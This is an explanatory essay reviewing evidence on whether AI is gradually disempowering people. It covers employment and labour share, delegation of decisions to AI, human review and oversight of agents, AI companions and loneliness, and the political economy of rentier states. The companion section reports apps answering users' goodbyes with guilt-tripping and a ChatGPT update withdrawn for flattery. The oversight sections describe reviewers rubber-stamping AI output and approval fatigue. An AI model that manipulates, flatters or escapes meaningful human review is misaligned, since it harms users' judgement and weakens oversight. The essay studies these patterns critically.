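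The share of national income that goes to workers has fallen, though. Employees' pay and benefits now make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. This is lower than the 60% labour share that Kulveit and colleagues give, partly because it leaves out the earnings of self-employed people and is measured against a larger total that includes the wear and tear on buildings and machines.

If AI were replacing workers throughout the economy, workers' share of total income would fall, but it can fall for many other reasons. It fell from about 58% in 1970 to about 53% in the mid-2010s, before firms could replace staff with generative AI. It also falls whenever profits grow faster than pay. If pay rises by 3% in a year when total income rises by 5%, a share of 51% becomes 50%, even though workers are earning more.

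The AI boom could lower workers' share of income without displacing anyone. Chip companies can make large profits from selling to data centres, and the data centres' equipment loses value quickly. Both the profits and the depreciation count towards the part of gross income that doesn't go to workers. The missing young workers could explain only a little of the fall, because they amount to about 1% of employees and earn less than average. Their lost pay would lower the share by well under one percentage point. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI is replacing people, though it is a reason to watch how income is divided.

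### What an early sign would look like

Research so far can't establish whether AI will eventually do most work. Its results come from a period when AI accounted for a small share of working hours, and much of the data ends before the autumn of 2026. Weak entry-level hiring might be the start of a much wider change, or a one-time adjustment that ends once firms have worked out which junior tasks no longer need people.

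Most of these studies compare jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed. This method will become less informative if AI keeps improving. If AI reduced employment by 10% in every occupation, both groups would shrink equally and the comparison would show no effect. Researchers would instead have to look at the share of adults who work and the hours they work.

The share of American adults who are working or actively looking for work fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.8% in September 2026, according to SmarterArticles. This total doesn't show how much of the fall came from people retiring, studying or giving up looking for work. Limiting the count to people aged 25–54 would remove most of the effect of retirement. A recession would also reduce employment, but it would normally reduce output too.

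A stronger sign of displacement would be a sustained fall in employment among people aged 25–54 while output kept growing. The decline would begin in jobs exposed to AI and spread to older workers, and firms would dismiss experienced staff as well as hire fewer juniors. There are only faint signs of a spread to older workers. Among firms in ADP's payroll data since 2021, employment of 26–30-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by about 7 points relative to the least exposed. In the sample that goes back to 2018, the estimate was smaller and not statistically significant.

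What happens to displaced workers matters even more. If a translator who loses her job becomes a teacher on similar pay, AI has taken over an occupation without reducing the need for human workers. It would be much more worrying if displaced workers were taking lower-paid jobs or leaving work altogether, and if competition from them were also lowering pay in less exposed jobs. Rising pay among people who still had jobs would not be very reassuring, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model can climb for years before they collapse.

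A recovery in general hiring would count against such a future if firms also took on young translators, programmers and accountants again while using more AI than ever. The decline since 2022 would then look more like a temporary slump. But Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026, and that firms expect it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

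## Whether people are handing their decisions to AI

A person can keep her job but stop making the decisions that used to come with it, and employment records would not show the change. Suppose a recruiter has 400 applications for three posts. If she reads them all and asks an AI model about the difficult ones, she still makes the decisions, with advice from the model. If the model ranks the applications and she reads only the top ten, she chooses from a list the model has already narrowed down. If the firm lets the model pick three people and send the offers, the model makes the decision alone.

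The firm's records look the same in the first two cases, with three hires and the recruiter's signature on each, but in the second case nobody read 390 of the applications. Tony Bader, a company executive, points out in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision but not who shaped it. He expects people to defer to AI routinely because they are short of time, already have a clear answer in front of them and would make more work for themselves by questioning it.

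How often people approve AI's proposals doesn't show whether they are handing their decisions to it. If 95 of every 100 proposals are good, a careful reviewer approves 95 and a reviewer who never looks approves 100, so they differ only in the five cases where AI is wrong.

Poland's labour offices are a documented example of people handing decisions to a computer, although their scoring system was much simpler than today's AI. From 2014, a computer sorted unemployed people into three groups based on a questionnaire, and the group determined what help they could get. Clerks formally made the decision and could overrule the computer, but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. It found that clerks lacked time, feared their supervisors' reaction or believed the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled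 against parts of the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019, so people could still take these decisions back.

### Personal decisions

The most detailed evidence about private life comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic published in January 2026 with two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and rated each one from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of distortion.

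| Kind of distortion | What could happen | Example | Conversations with signs that it did happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | AI confirms that a technical glitch proves a conspiracy against the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | AI's moral verdict replaces the user's own | AI calls a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave | None found |
| Action | The user does something that doesn't fit their values | AI writes every message to a romantic interest and the user sends them unchanged | 0.018% |

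The ratings measure potential for harm, which is much more common than the signs of actual harm in the last column. A doctor who explains a patient's illness and controls his prescriptions has similar potential to mislead him, but she harms him only if she steers him away from what he would want. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Still, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

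Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

The figures for actual harm are probably too low. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude, and someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false. Most users who showed signs of reality distortion kept believing what Claude had confirmed. Users who regretted their actions said so more clearly, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The ratings also contain errors. In a test against human raters, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but a one-level error can still confuse moderate with severe.

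To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months, and the researchers did not determine its cause. Conversations about relationships, health and similar subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects.

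The people who rated conversations, or their reasons for rating them, may also have changed. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 have this potential and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 50 conversations rise from 5% of the sample to 6.7%, although nobody is relying on AI more.

Users gave a thumbs up to the flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. This was true even when the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but not when the user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Developers who train AI to earn approval could therefore make it more disempowering without meaning to. Sharma's group tested this with 360 prompts designed to invite bad answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and chose among them with one of the preference models Anthropic uses in training,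 which predict which answers people will like. Choosing the answers the model rated highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

People who handed decisions to Claude rarely needed persuading. They asked "what should I do" or "am I wrong", usually accepted the reply, and seldom pushed back. That doesn't make them disempowered in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, since someone who sends an AI-written apology keeps their income and their vote. *Who's in Charge?* offers a possible link between handing over decisions and that kind of disempowerment. If teams of people and AI take work from people without AI, and their output no longer reflects their human members' values, more of the economy could drift away from what people want. The conversations don't test this prediction.

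### Supervising instead of doing

Many people now check AI's work instead of doing the work themselves. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports this from an MIT study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025, the researchers interviewed the people introducing generative AI and, where possible, those using it. Doctors at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, tried editing AI's draft replies to patients instead of writing their own. Field staff at an insurer were to review AI's summaries of the rules instead of searching the manuals.

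Some companies chose carefully which decisions to hand over. One used a language model to sort customers' questions into categories but gave each category a fixed reply, because the company couldn't predict what the model would write. An insurance company's staff proposed more than 300 uses for AI in 2023, and about 30 went live.

Armstrong and Shah found no significant layoffs linked to these projects. But most of the companies were large, established, and slow to change, and many interviewees were managers, who may not know how closely their staff check AI's work. The interviews also ended just as the companies began discussing agents.

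Checking AI's work takes expertise. Someone applying for approval of a new drug can safely use an AI's draft only if she knows what a correct application looks like, and she probably learned that by writing applications herself. If employers keep hiring fewer junior staff, as the payroll records suggest they have been, fewer people will eventually be able to supervise AI.

The best evidence on agents comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change. In Chin and colleagues' terms, these users gave up most of the lower level of control and kept most of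 the higher one. A request from someone who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions on average, compared with about five for a novice. The experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so handing over more of the work was not a sign that people had lost control of it.

People also check individual steps less as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but people who approve each step have less need to interrupt the agent, because they can stop it by refusing permission. So the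 higher interruption rate doesn't show that experienced users supervise as closely as new users, or that they interrupt at the right moments.

Asking people to approve every step may not achieve much. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for letting another AI model handle them. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi similarly argue in a position paper that repeated requests may make people pay less attention, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*.

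Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% figure doesn't show how much the human decided, and human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a mistake, whereas refusing a loan to someone who needs it urgently is harder to undo.

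### Whether people catch AI's mistakes

Human review protects people only if reviewers can tell good advice from bad. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overruled an AI adviser in 30.5% of decisions, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. For every 100 decisions, overruling the AI introduced about 21 errors and corrected about 10, so participants would have made about 11 fewer errors by always following its advice.

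The way the AI presented its advice affected how much participants trusted it in general, but didn't help them tell correct advice from wrong advice. With one version, they followed 67.8% of correct advice and overruled 43.8% of wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of correct advice and overruled 35.4% of wrong advice.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, which is when a human check should be most useful. When the AI's answer was right, participants who saw its two best guesses did 17.4 percentage points better than people without help. When it was wrong, they did 5.3 points better, a difference that could be due to chance. The same imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answer.

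People can also trust AI too little. In a question-answering contest for teams of people and AI, described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that started with the right answer abandoned it on AI advice only 1.7% of the time, but they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice. Having their own answer before they took the AI's may have made these teams harder to mislead, though the tasks differ too much to be sure. If so, the recruiter would do better to form a view of the applications before she sees the ranking.

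Teams judged much worse when an AI agreed with them or when the AIs agreed with each other. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had the correct answer abandoned it more than 10% of the time. If two models tend to make the same mistakes, asking one to check the other could therefore make people more confident in a wrong answer.

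Review worked better in a test of legal work. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court may rule against them by default, after checking that the claim meets certain requirements. That check matters because no defendant is present to point out errors. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people working alone were less accurate than an AI assistant on every requirement. People who used the assistant caught most of its wrong recommendations, though not all, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors. This was a test of the tool, so it doesn't show how carefully a busy court clerk would check cases after handling many of them.

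These experiments don't support a general claim that people approve whatever AI proposes without scrutiny. But human reviewers made the results worse in the first experiment, which gives an employer who cares only about accuracy a reason to remove them from some tasks. People might still want someone in the process who can hear an appeal or take responsibility, even if that makes the results less accurate.

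### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Sharing decisions with AI can also produce better results than people achieve without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, the standard practice. In the other group, AI assessed each scan first, decided whether one radiologist or two should read it, and highlighted suspicious areas.

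Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the true difference could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI didn't make these cancers substantially more common.

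This is a real transfer of decisions, because AI chose which scans a second person would read. Earlier results from the same trial showed that it reduced the number of readings by 44%. But a radiologist still looked at every scan, and the trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. The researchers could also check the results, since most missed cancers eventually become apparent. A recruiter never finds out how the people she rejected would have performed, so her firm could use a poor ranking of applicants for years without noticing.

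People who get good results with AI may not be able to manage without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomised, so other changes may have contributed. If the doctors lost some skill, switching the AI off would leave patients worse off than before the clinics adopted it, at least for a while.

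### Competition, convenience or better results

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force people to give up decisions. The clearest support comes from Armstrong and Shah, who found that many long-established companies experimented quickly with AI because they feared that newer rivals would use it to take their business. But some companies introduced AI so that staff who were already using it could do so safely, and hospitals wanted to relieve doctors of paperwork that was driving them out of the profession.

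These companies wanted to use AI because they feared their rivals, but that doesn't mean the fear made them give up oversight. They mostly kept a person in charge of checking the output, and they differed a good deal in what they handed over to AI. Armstrong and Shah take this variety as evidence that managers still have a choice. A critic could answer that managers will have less choice once some firms stop checking and undercut the rest.

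Elsewhere, people handed over decisions with little or no competitive pressure. Polish labour offices weren't competing for unemployed people, but their clerks were short of time. Swedish hospitals weren't competing for each other's patients, but the screening programme got better results with fewer readings. People who asked Claude what to write to an ex-partner had no business to lose, but they found its answers useful. Claude Code's users may face competition at work, but the gradual rise in automatic approval looks more like growing trust. Its longest uninterrupted runs also lengthened steadily between model releases instead of jumping with each one.

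Convenience and competition overlap as explanations. AI is convenient partly because developers compete to make it convenient, and the higher ratings for flagged conversations suggest that some of what users like may be bad for them. Better performance can also create competitive pressure. If human reviewers slow a bank's lending decisions without making them more accurate, the bank has a reason to remove them even without rivals, and a stronger reason if a rival has already removed its own.

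The best evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument would show firms dropping human checks that protected customers or workers because rivals without those checks were cheaper. Researchers could look for this by comparing firms in the same trade that face many rivals with firms that face few, measuring how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they catch errors. None of these studies made that comparison, and none examined armies, where deciding more slowly than an opponent could be most dangerous.

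On present evidence, convenience and better results are enough to explain why people hand most of these decisions to AI, and competition seems to speed up the process in business. Limiting competition would therefore slow it less than Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies. But decisions that people hand over for convenience are easier to take back than those they hand over under competitive pressure, as long as they still have the skill to make them. A Claude Code user can return to approving every step by changing a setting, whereas a firm that brought back human checks after its rivals had dropped them would have to keep paying for those checks.

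## Whether AI companions are replacing human relationships

Some people turn to AI for company as well as advice. Kulveit and colleagues list companionship among the roles in which AI could compete with people, and people could lose influence by losing that role, as they could by losing a job. Friends influence each other partly because they need each other. A man who depends on two friends for company has a reason to listen when one of them tells him he is drinking too much. If he gets most of his company from an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, his friends lose some of that influence. The business that runs the chatbot gains some, because it can change what the chatbot praises or recommends to millions of users at once. Sharma's group found the most potential for AI to distort people's judgement in personal conversations. Companions could also help to spread the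 kind of ideas that Kulveit's group fear, which become popular without doing people any good.

### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI for companionship or personal support range from about one in eight to three in four, depending on the question. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 12% for those who turn to chatbots for personal support. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites the much higher figure, which counts everyone who has ever used an AI companion, though more than half of teenagers said they used one at least a few times a month. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four in five teenagers use chatbots for these two purposes, but this combined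 total doesn't show how many only want help with homework.

The clearest figures for adults come from Britain. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults, chosen to match the census, about the past year. A third had used AI for "companionship, social interaction or emotional support", but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures are a better guide to replacement, since someone who has sought comfort from AI once hasn't replaced a relationship with it. Most people used general assistants, and only 5% used AI designed for companionship. In the United States, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users had "significant emotional or social" dealings with AI.

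In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a few users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

Most young people with AI companions in a Gallup survey also had a close friend. The survey covered more than 16,000 young people around the world, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had a companion, about four-fifths of companion users would still have had a close friend. They may have been seeing that friend less often than before, though.

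### Why lonely users are weak evidence of harm

Companion users could be lonelier than other people even if companions helped them, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. If 80 of the lonely people and 80 of the others start using a companion, and 20 of the lonely users stop being lonely as a result, 60 of the 160 users are still lonely (38%), compared with 120 of the 840 non-users (14%).

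Researchers can partly avoid this problem by following the same people over time. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* covers more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. People who increased their use of chatbots for company later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not clearly predict later changes, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Dunigan Folk, who co-wrote the study, calls the effects small in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* and warns against describing them as a "spiral". An event such as a divorce could make a person both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots.

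Zhang and colleagues followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Those still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with people only in the follow-up survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being, so they can't tell which changed first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants took part in that survey, and a quarter of those 439 had stopped using Character.AI.

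### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Trials that randomly assign people to a chatbot address the problem more directly, and some have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), one session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Using a companion for a week also reduced loneliness, mainly, it seemed, because people felt heard. They got more relief than they had expected. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several universities in which students' loneliness fell over the semester with or without the AI support, but more steeply with it.

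Other trials found much less. The best known is a four-week study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with new university students. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compares a companion chatbot with word games, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises that trial's results. Kirk's group and Ibrahim's group tested whether the AI's manner made a difference.

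| Trial | Dose | Comparison | Loneliness and social life | Attachment or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, at least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text or voice, and different topics, but no group without AI | Loneliness and time with people both fell slightly | Greater among heavier users |
| UBC | 296 students, daily for two weeks | Texting an unfamiliar student, or a one-sentence diary | Loneliness fell about 2% with the chatbot or diary, and 9% with the student | Fewer kept going than with the student |
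| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 people, daily for 21 days | Word games | No overall effect on loneliness or relationships | Word games were more habit-forming |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, 5–10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Friendlier and colder versions of one model | Friendliness had no effect on social health | Friendlier versions made parting sadder, by 6 points out of 100 |
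| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, every other day for three weeks | Flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Satisfaction with social life was 5.51 out of 7 with flattering AI and 5.70 with neutral AI; time with people was the same | People were almost as inclined to ask flattering AI for advice as friends and family |

Everyone in the OpenAI and MIT trial used ChatGPT, so the small falls in loneliness and socialising might have happened anyway, perhaps because of holidays or the season. People who used it for longer were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more, but they chose how long to talk, and those who were already lonely may have chosen to talk for longer. The first version of the paper reported benefits from voice conversations, but another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reported no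 significant effects from the types of conversation the researchers had assigned.

Participants in that trial also averaged just over five minutes of use a day, so it is a poor test of what happens to someone who talks to a companion all evening. The UBC researchers' chatbot did improve students' moods, but they add that students have plenty of people to meet, so a chatbot might do more for isolated older people.

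Talking to AI for a few minutes a day can change whom people want to talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, reanalysed data from the 981 people in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Over the four weeks, the share who would discuss personal issues with AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would discuss them with a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The shift towards AI appeared among people assigned to personal or open-ended conversations, but not among those assigned to impersonal ones. Because people were assigned at random, the conversations themselves probably caused the shift. But most participants would still have talked to a person, and the researchers didn't record whom anyone actually confided in.

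Kirk and colleagues found that, over a month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Friendlier models were 11 points more engaging than colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only four points more by the twentieth.

### What happened when people gave AI up

The best evidence that AI replaces human contact comes from people who mostly weren't using it for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers blocked AI assistants for two weeks for half the participants and for one day for the rest. Only about 3% of the participants' earlier conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

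The people who went without AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others and saw other people in person more often. They didn't spend less time working. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. The difference in loneliness was small. At the end of the two weeks, it was about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to the 46th, and it was still there two weeks later. General well-being didn't change.

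This result warrants caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for staying off AI, so some may have used the fortnight to see more of their friends. More of the one-day group also dropped out before the final survey (26%, compared with 14% of the two-week group). The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment relies on assumptions about the people who left. OpenAI partly funded the study but had no part in its design or analysis.

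If the result holds up, ordinary assistants may matter more than companions because many more people use them. Some neighbours get to know each other by asking small questions, such as how to fix a tap, that people might now ask an assistant instead.

### What companies gain from attachment

Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train AI on people's reactions to single conversations, where friendliness is most appealing. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three kinds of AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A developer competing for users therefore has a reason to make its AI warm and agreeable, even if users gain nothing from this in the long run. Kirk's group found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale across 100 leading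 models from 2023 to 2025.

This pressure has a limit, because people liked the most intensely friendly version less than a moderate one and became less attached to it. This is only partly reassuring, because the moderate version produced the most attachment of the five in the trial, and the typical model of 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level of friendliness.

How much a company gains from users' attachment depends on how it makes money. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing, but it does gain if users are too attached to cancel. One that sells advertising or virtual gifts also profits from the extra hour. Some companion apps try to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and two colleagues found that popular apps responded to more than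 a third of users' goodbyes with guilt, hints of missing out or similar tactics.

Companies have changed or restricted their chatbots when users' attachment became an embarrassment or a legal risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it was too flattering, and admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, which also faced lawsuits from bereaved families, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. But customer demand can have the opposite effect. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many people missed its warmer manner that the company brought it back for paying users.

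### What the law requires

By the middle of 2026, at least eleven American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human and to have a plan for mental health crises. For minors, operators must also block sexual content and enforce regular breaks, as Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains. Private individuals can sue under California's law, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

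Those rules mostly deal with honesty and emergencies. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) reports that Oregon and Washington have gone further by regulating how chatbots keep people engaged. Both laws take effect in January 2027. Washington's restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, and IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the examples of imitating a romantic partner and asking for gifts to keep the relationship going. Washington's law applies to all competing companies at once, as the two-pilot rule does for airlines.

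Adults have much less protection from attachment to AI companions, and many would resent a law that told them whom or what to confide in. Yet many also share the worry behind these laws. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of American adults in a May 2026 poll expected AI to weaken bonds between people. The poll measured opinion rather than changes in friendships, but it suggests that companies could face more restrictions if the evidence of harm grew stronger.

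### From fewer conversations to less influence

The evidence so far suggests that AI companions are replacing a small part of human contact. Some people take problems to AI that they would once have taken to a friend, and regular users may see slightly less of other people as a result. Few seem to have replaced their friends with a chatbot. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people also resumed some human contact within two weeks of losing access to AI, which is evidence against a permanent loss.

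They could do so because the relatives and colleagues they turned to were still there. A trial that changes one person's habits can't show what would happen if a whole circle of friends had gradually turned to AI. If a woman talks to a chatbot instead of ringing her sister, the sister loses company too, without having chosen to. This resembles the demand externality in the layoff model, and it means studies of individuals could underestimate both the harm and the difficulty of reversing it. Researchers would have to introduce or withdraw AI across whole schools or villages to measure these effects.

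AI companions would bring people closer to disempowerment if they changed what people believed or wanted, whereas even widespread loneliness wouldn't by itself take away anyone's income or vote. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, people who had used friendlier AI rated the likelihood that AI is really conscious about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who had used colder AI. A single conversation had no such effect, and most participants still didn't think AI was conscious. But voters who came to believe it was, even without losing any friends, might support the property rights for AI that Roger expected societies to withhold.

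## Whether people who are no longer needed at work would keep political power

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose much of their political influence once governments no longer need their taxes, work or military service. If they are wrong, AI could take most jobs and still leave voters in control of what happens next.

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views, shares this worry in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). He thinks people could be losing power even while they still vote, and borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights that nothing else supports.

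Since 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment has barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. But after federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in 1877, Southern states kept them from the polls with violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, though the amendment was still in force. Being needed at work didn't protect Black voters either, since Southern landowners needed Black workers throughout this period. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work, and a sharecropper in debt to his landlord mostly couldn't.

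### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the argument furthest, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think governments look after people because people bring in revenue and can threaten a government's hold on power. They add that wanting a human to do a job doesn't ensure anyone will pay for it. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have no financial reason to fund schools.

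Drago and Laine compare a future in which people are no longer needed at work to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people's work. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil does. Oil eventually runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials. A government that wanted to tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind countries that spent the money on more AI.

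One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A rise in the corporate share towards those levels would be a useful warning, but Norway is one of the world's most secure democracies, so the percentage alone can't show whether people are losing political power.

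*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats a collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Drago and Laine consider it the default outcome if nobody changes the incentives. They accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but expect the incentives to prevail eventually.

The economist Roger Myerson, who shared a Nobel prize in 2007, sees a danger to democracy even if most people still have jobs. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "networkers", who could work from home during the pandemic, from "caretakers", who had to work in person. Motors replaced human muscle, and electricity carried information that people had to process, which created millions of office jobs for an educated middle class. The growth of that class may have helped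 democracy to spread. AI can learn networkers' jobs from records of their work, so fewer people could direct larger companies and government departments. An accountant who became a care worker might earn enough to live on, but she would no longer be one of the many people a large organisation needs in order to act.

Myerson's remedy is to strengthen the local foundations of political institutions. In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024), he argues that successful states maintain a working relationship between local and national politics. National leaders need agents who put the state above any local connections, but people who invest in a place need confidence that the state will protect what they build there. AI could give national leaders administrators with no local connections, which would reduce their need to bargain with people in the provinces. Elected councils with their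 own revenue and powers would give residents another base for resistance. Myerson calls current predictions about AI's social effects informed speculation, and his account of the middle class and democracy is a suggestion rather than a measured effect.

### What oil money does to governments

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test of this question, and political scientists have argued about them for decades. Many studies found that countries with more oil were less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil might not be the cause. For example, if a country has always had weak courts, few manufacturers would invest there, leaving oil as its main source of income. Weak courts would also make it easier for a dictator to rule. Oil dependence and dictatorship would then occur together even if neither affected the other.

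Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled records going back to 1800 and looked at what happened within each country as its resource income rose or fell. This removes the effect of anything about a country that never changes. They measured democracy with the Polity index, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, eight showed signs of a curse, 19 showed the opposite pattern and 26 showed no clear pattern. They didn't find a curse using statistical models of 163 countries either.

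Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. One of their two objections is that comparing oil states only with their own past leaves out a control group. If oil states rise from 20 to 30 on the index while similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60, oil may have held the oil states back even though they became more democratic. Oil states made some progress after the mid-1970s, but other countries made much more.

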